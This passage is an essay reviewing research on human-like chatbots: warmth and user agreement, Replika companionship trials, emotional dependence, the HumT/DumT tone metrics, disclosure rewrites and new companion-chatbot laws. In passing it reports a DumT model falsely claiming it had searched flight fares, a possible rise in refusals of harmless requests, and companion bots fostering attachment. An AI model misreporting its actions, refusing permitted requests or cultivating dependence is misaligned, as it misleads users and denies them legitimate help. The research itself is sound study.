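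When the chatbot was wrong, participants using the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer (p = 0.03). Warmth did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers or change whether people checked other sources. Both results can hold because each question had three wrong options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

I consider the effect on agreement promising but tentative. It is one significant result among several tests of warmth, and the analysis adjusted for people's confidence and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. Participants reported both after answering, so if warmth affects those judgments, the adjustment could distort the estimated effect of warmth. Participants also rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, against 5.7 for the warmer one, so the study did not compare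 a warm chatbot with a cold one.

People's habits mattered more in whether they checked answers. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to look elsewhere. A plainer tone may do little for people who never check.

### Three weeks with a companion

A few minutes of chat about food can't make anyone dependent or weaken a friendship. Guingrich and Graziano ran a longer test, randomly assigning 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of these, 155 finished, 78 in the chatbot group and 77 in the word-game group.

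Being assigned to the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or on social health, a score based on questions about friendship, support and belonging. It also didn't significantly change how helpful or harmful people thought their daily task was for their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14 (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference had disappeared by day 21. In a survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot users who responded had continued using Replika after the trial ended, compared with 62% of the word-game players who had continued playing Wordle.

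These results are reassuring about casual use, but they are much weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion because they are lonely, since these participants were paid to use an app they hadn't chosen. Groups of fewer than 80 may also be too small to reveal modest effects. And the comparison can't isolate the effect of human-likeness, because a chatbot differs from a crossword in many other ways.

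Guingrich and Graziano place more weight on a separate analysis of anthropomorphism within the chatbot group. People who began with a stronger desire for social connection attributed more human traits to Replika, and people who saw it as more human reported a larger impact on their social lives. In the statistical model, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the association between wanting connection and reporting an impact. They call this a key mechanism and say it may be cause for concern.

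The analysis can't establish that mechanism, because nobody randomly assigned people to see Replika as more or less human. Someone who enjoyed the app might well rate it as more human and also say it had a bigger impact. The measure of impact also ignored direction, so "very helpful" and "very harmful" counted equally. When the researchers accounted for direction, people who anthropomorphized Replika more reported more helpful effects, with strong correlations of 0.61 to 0.71. Anthropomorphism was not significantly related to their social-health scores. Users may be wrong about what is good for them, but these results are not evidence that seeing Replika as human harmed them.

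Guingrich and Graziano summarize a four-week study of 981 people who talked to ChatGPT. Those who spent longer with it were lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent. The associations were small and may arise because lonely people talk to chatbots for longer.

### What dependence looks like

Dependence is easier to recognize in the conversations of people who chose to use a companion app. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters. They coded signs of excessive emotional reliance separately from signs of harm, because a person can be attached to a chatbot without being harmed by it.

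One woman told her AI partner that she felt guilty for not making enough time for it, and complained that it no longer sent her poems and flowers. Another user asked a chatbot called Psychologist how to interpret changes in his relationship with a girl he liked, and kept returning for advice. A third was sad to be venting to an AI because she felt as though she had nobody else. When a man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, it asked for his name, and he angrily demanded that it pretend to be human for once.

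In two of these cases, the user was upset because the chatbot had stopped acting like a person. A dry assistant would never have sent poems, so human-like behavior may well have helped create the attachment. But once a user is attached, suddenly making the chatbot less human-like could also cause distress.

These conversations can't show how common dependence is, because the donors were volunteers and some of the codes are broad. For example, a user who asked a chatbot to tell a story about its life as a spy counted as treating it as a "genuine companion".

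It is also hard to tell what the chatbot caused. One woman in the study was struggling with her family and her relationship, and her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist. She replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. Nguyen and colleagues include this among the negative emotions that accompanied her disclosures, but the advice was sensible, and she might have said the same to a friend. The most serious reports concern suicide, including a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old who had allegedly become deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, but case reports cannot separate the effect of human-like wording from other possible causes.

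A trial comparing the same AI companion with and without declarations of affection would have to recruit new users, because if it included people who already depend on that affection, it would also measure their pain at losing it.

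## Why AI systems sound human and what makes them sound less so

Developers turn a language model into an assistant through post-training, a further stage of training that often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare replies to the same message, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of reply they prefer.

*I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* objects that developers collect and use these judgments without considering whether words that suit a person also suit a machine. A friend who writes "I'm here for you" makes a commitment, and you can reproach them if they never call. Cheng and her coauthors consider the same sentence deceptive when it comes from a chatbot, because the chatbot has made no commitment.

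Another of Cheng's papers suggests that raters don't, on average, favor human-like replies. If that is right, we can't conclude that RLHF is what makes chatbots sound human.

### How HumT scores a text

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, introduced a metric for human-like tone, meaning how far a text reads as said by a particular person and not by an impersonal source. AnthroScore rates how a writer describes a system, whereas HumT rates the system's own words. It works in four steps:

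1. Take the first 300 characters of the text.
2. Put "He said", "She said" and "It said" in front of it, which gives three versions.
3. Use GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to calculate the probability of each version.
4. Add the first two probabilities, divide by the third, and take the logarithm.

For a text s, the score is

HumT(s) = log [ (P("He said" + s) + P("She said" + s)) / P("It said" + s) ].

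Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-2 gives "He said Hello!" a probability of 4 in a million, "She said Hello!" 5 in a million and "It said Hello!" 3 in a million. The ratio is 9/3 = 3, and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. If the three figures for a line of computer code were 1, 1 and 4 in a million, the ratio would be 0.5 and the score about −0.7. (The formula adds up two human openings but has only one non-human opening, so a text that fits all three equally well scores 0.69. Comparisons between texts therefore mean more than whether a single score is above zero.)

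As a check, four students who knew the project judged whether each of 120 texts was more likely to come from a human-like or a non-human-like source. They largely agreed, and the texts they called human-like scored higher on average. Texts with pronouns, especially "I", and warm words tend to score high, as does "You can call me Claude". Texts with long words and analytical language tend to score low.

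Because of the 300-character limit, the end of a long reply doesn't affect the score, even if a chatbot finishes a page about tax law by saying how much it enjoyed the conversation.

### Where the tone comes from

Cheng and colleagues found that people's answers scored higher than language models' answers to the same prompts, and that the models' answers scored higher than general web text. Since models learn from web text before post-training, the researchers attribute the second difference to post-training and the conversational setting.

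These two explanations are hard to separate. The web is full of product pages and news reports, which address nobody in particular, while a chatbot replies to someone. A model without post-training might also sound human when continuing a conversation. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers would have to score the same model's replies before and after it, which *HUMT DUMT* does not do.

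The title of a more recent paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the explanation. The researchers compared models before and after post-training on records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people had to decide whether strings such as "bunkpunk" and "seaplane" were English words. The researchers measured how much probability each model assigned to the participants' actual responses. Post-trained models almost always predicted these responses less well than the same models before post-training, although the average differences were small (0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations, depending on the type of post-training).

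This doesn't conflict with HumT, because the two papers measure different things. A model can be bad at predicting which button a person will press and still open its replies with "Happy to help!" *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses "human-like" in a third sense, to mean similar to ordinary human writing. It reports that post-training moves a model's text away from such writing and toward a recognizable assistant style. That style may be chatty and first-person, and so score high on HumT, even though few people write that way.

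### What raters prefer

Cheng and colleagues measured human-like tone in more than 400,000 examples from five datasets that record which of two texts people preferred. In all five, the preferred texts had a less human-like tone on average. The largest difference was in PRISM, a collection of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, where the preferred replies were about 4% less human-like on the metric's scale. Greetings were a possible exception, since people tended to prefer the more human-like reply, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

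They describe this as a preference among users, which fits well only for the three datasets in which people judged chatbot replies. The ratings in UltraFeedback came from an AI model, and Stanford Human Preferences records votes on human-written Reddit comments. Still, the pattern also appears in the other three datasets.

It is less clear that people were reacting to tone. When one user asked how to make some code run asynchronously, the losing reply was "No problem, I can help you with that!" The winning reply was less human-like, but it also answered the question by listing several ways to do it.

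Even so, the result weakens the idea that raters are responsible for chatbots' human-like manner. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on randomly chosen pairs from these datasets, its HumT score fell. The manner may instead come from the example replies that developers give models to imitate, or from a deliberate choice to make a product friendly. Cheng and colleagues' criticism of RLHF is still reasonable as advice about what developers should ask raters to consider.

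*HUMT DUMT* also examines what a human-like tone suggests about a speaker. The researchers used the same formula with different phrases, for instance comparing "My friend said" with "The stranger said" to measure social closeness. Across the datasets, human-like tone correlated positively with closeness (0.87), femininity (0.47) and warmth (0.45), and negatively with social status (−0.80). The researchers worry that closeness and warmth encourage users to trust or rely on a chatbot too much, and that language that is both feminine and low in status reinforces a stereotype of women as assistants.

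The last worry fits the history of voice assistants, many of which launched with female voices. But GPT-2 produced both measures in each correlation, so these figures mainly show which speakers GPT-2 associates with a given way of talking. The students' labels are some evidence that readers make the same associations, but not that the language changes how people treat women or how much they trust a chatbot.

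### Training a model to sound less human

DumT is a method for lowering a model's HumT score. The researchers chose 500 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply was also the less human-like one, and used them to train Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely and the other less likely. On 3,565 new prompts, the resulting model had a significantly lower average HumT score than either the original or a version trained on random pairs.

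Cheng and colleagues' claim that DumT does this without sacrificing performance is only partly true. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model rates the better of two replies more highly, overall accuracy rose from 65% to 70%, but accuracy on one set of easy chat questions fell from 91% to 12%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had come to give higher ratings to the replies that the benchmark counts as worse. The researchers respond that the benchmark rewards openings such as "Sure, I can help with that!" The version trained on random pairs also did badly on these questions, scoring 22%.

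DumT's accuracy also fell on RewardBench questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, where the better reply is the one that helps. It scored 49%, against 74% for both the original model and the version trained on random pairs. This drop is harder to explain by tone, and a developer would want to know whether the new model also refuses more harmless requests.

The researchers also asked people to compare replies from DumT and the original model on 500 prompts where the two differed clearly in tone. DumT won 40% of the comparisons and the original 36%, which is not a significant difference. Some participants found the original friendlier, while others found it too wordy, and one disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry" after a user mentioned a death in the family. This suggests developers could remove much of the friendliness without making most users less satisfied, at least in single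 replies.

A lower score does not make a reply more honest. When a user asked for the cheapest flight from Rome to Vienna, the DumT model dropped the original's "I'd be happy to help", began with "I've searched for the cheapest flights", and listed a fare of €69.99. A Llama model on its own can't look up fares, so the plainer reply still contained a false claim about what the system had done. The participant preferred it because it was less wordy.

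Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that HumT covers only the tone aspect of human-likeness, that they tested it only in English, and that GPT-2 reflects American norms about how people talk. When they simply instructed models to sound less human, the replies were stilted and people liked them less.

### Rewriting replies by hand

Developers can also decide which features to remove. For *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng and colleagues recruited 350 people in the United States to review 700 exchanges between a user and a chatbot. Two people per exchange highlighted whatever seemed human-like and rewrote the reply to make it less so.

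At least one of the two readers found human-like behavior in about 80% of the exchanges. Readers flagged signs of feelings or opinions in 46%, and suggestions of physical actions in 18%. These figures go beyond the position paper's examples, but they are probably higher than a typical user would report, because the task told people to look for human-like wording, the researchers chose the exchanges partly to cover a range of behaviors, and an exchange counted even if only one reader flagged it.

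The researchers compiled 28 types of intervention from earlier papers and the participants' edits. Some are familiar, such as removing "I" or stating that the system is an AI. Thirteen came only from participants. For example, they replaced "we" when it seemed to count the system among humans, and corrected typos and factual errors because making mistakes seemed human to them.

The last of these shows that making a system less human-like and making it less harmful are different goals. Correcting an error is worthwhile however it affects the tone. But people may check a reply less if they see no mistakes in it, and the remaining errors could then do more damage.

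The inventory is a list of things to try. The researchers did not test whether the rewritten replies seemed less human to new readers. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's output, only five had tested this.

### How an edit can backfire

Some of the participants' rewrites show how easily an intervention goes wrong. The examples below come from *Dehumanizing Machines* and the slides of Cheng's lecture.

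| Intervention | Original reply | Rewritten reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that the system is an AI | "I was a young teenager from 2008 to 2012" | "I was a young AI from 2008 to 2012" | It still claims to remember growing up |
| Mention how the system works | "I am not dumb" | The same, plus "I have amassed great intelligence" | It now boasts |
| Use machine-like wording | "I don't remember" (about a childhood accident) | "I have insufficient data to properly respond to that query" | It still leaves open that there was a childhood |
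| Remove uncertainty | "Maybe corgi? Probably Chihuahua" | A plain list of popular small dogs | It reads like a reference book |

In the first three rows, the participant changed the wording but kept the false premise. A better reply to the question about the accident would be that a chatbot has no childhood. This is also a disclosure, and it works because it corrects the specific mistake in the question.

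Standard disclosures are often less successful. *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* gives the example "As an AI language model, I do not have personal opinions or biases". The sentence identifies the system as an AI, but it also suggests someone who has examined their own mind and found no bias. It is misleading too, because language models can reproduce biases in their training data. Another quoted disclosure, that happiness is different "for an AI like me", implies that the system has some kind of happiness.

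Expressions of uncertainty can make a reply sound more or less human. Adding "It may be true that" to a claim that Taylor Swift is the most influential artist of our time makes it sound less like a personal opinion. But "It seems that Lusaka is the capital of Zambia" sounds like a person trying to remember a fact. Requiring a model always to hedge, or never to, would therefore make some replies more human-like.

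Making a system sound less human can also conflict with accuracy. If a model is likely to be wrong about a drug dose, removing "probably" may make its answer seem less human but encourage people to rely on it too much. The answer could instead give the reason for doubt, for example that the dose depends on the type of infection. This warns the reader without implying that the system feels unsure.

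### What the law requires

Despite these problems, lawmakers have made disclosure a legal duty. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to state clearly that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), though the law does not explain how to apply that test. Operators must also, by default, remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. China's measures, in force since July 15, 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality for continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's translation (2026). Scientific American's *China’s Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone for Global AI* reported that an earlier draft called for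 a notice at login and every two hours after that. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, wrote that a disclosure duty under the European Union's AI Act would begin on August 2. Operators can write such a notice themselves and show it in a banner, which avoids the problems with a chatbot describing itself. A banner may well stop people from believing that a human is typing. It is less likely to prevent emotional dependence, because people who choose a companion app generally know that it is software, and most participants in the earlier chat experiment rated a chatbot as humanlike even though they knew what it was.

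### What technology workers say

Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, held focus groups with 30 American technology workers, including engineers, designers, product managers and policy analysts. The workers said they had little usable guidance on handling human-like behavior in their products. One engineer who wanted to control human-like features in a data tool asked, "how can you even define what it is to be human?" Another pointed out that guidelines written for one version of a model may not apply to the next.

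Their accounts also suggest that pressure from managers can matter more than what users want. A designer said that superiors were pushing for human-like features, although the company's own research had found that users had little interest in human-like output and cared more about being able to type a question in ordinary language. That fits the preference data in *HUMT DUMT*. The term "human-like" often covers both understanding ordinary language and sounding human, but a system can understand a casual question and give a plain answer.

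People in different jobs noticed different dangers. Policy analysts made 27 of the 35 comments about abuse and fraud. Writers worried more about factual errors that would embarrass a brand, and engineers treated human-likeness mainly as part of a model's quality. Díaz and colleagues point out that engineers usually design the tests for a model, so a company may never test for the problems that worry its other staff.

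These conversations took place in October and November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and companies may have better guidance now. Only four of the 30 participants had worked on training models, so the study is better evidence about the people who use and build on these systems than about the labs that decide how the models talk.

Díaz and colleagues advise developers to target specific human-like features rather than treat human-likeness as a single quantity to reduce, because some of it makes a product useful. They recommend measuring the hazard a feature creates and finding how far to reduce it to make people safer without spoiling the product. A bank, for example, could test whether removing "I completely understand how you feel" from its chatbot's replies makes customers more likely to check its advice, while still letting them ask about a missing payment in their own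 words.
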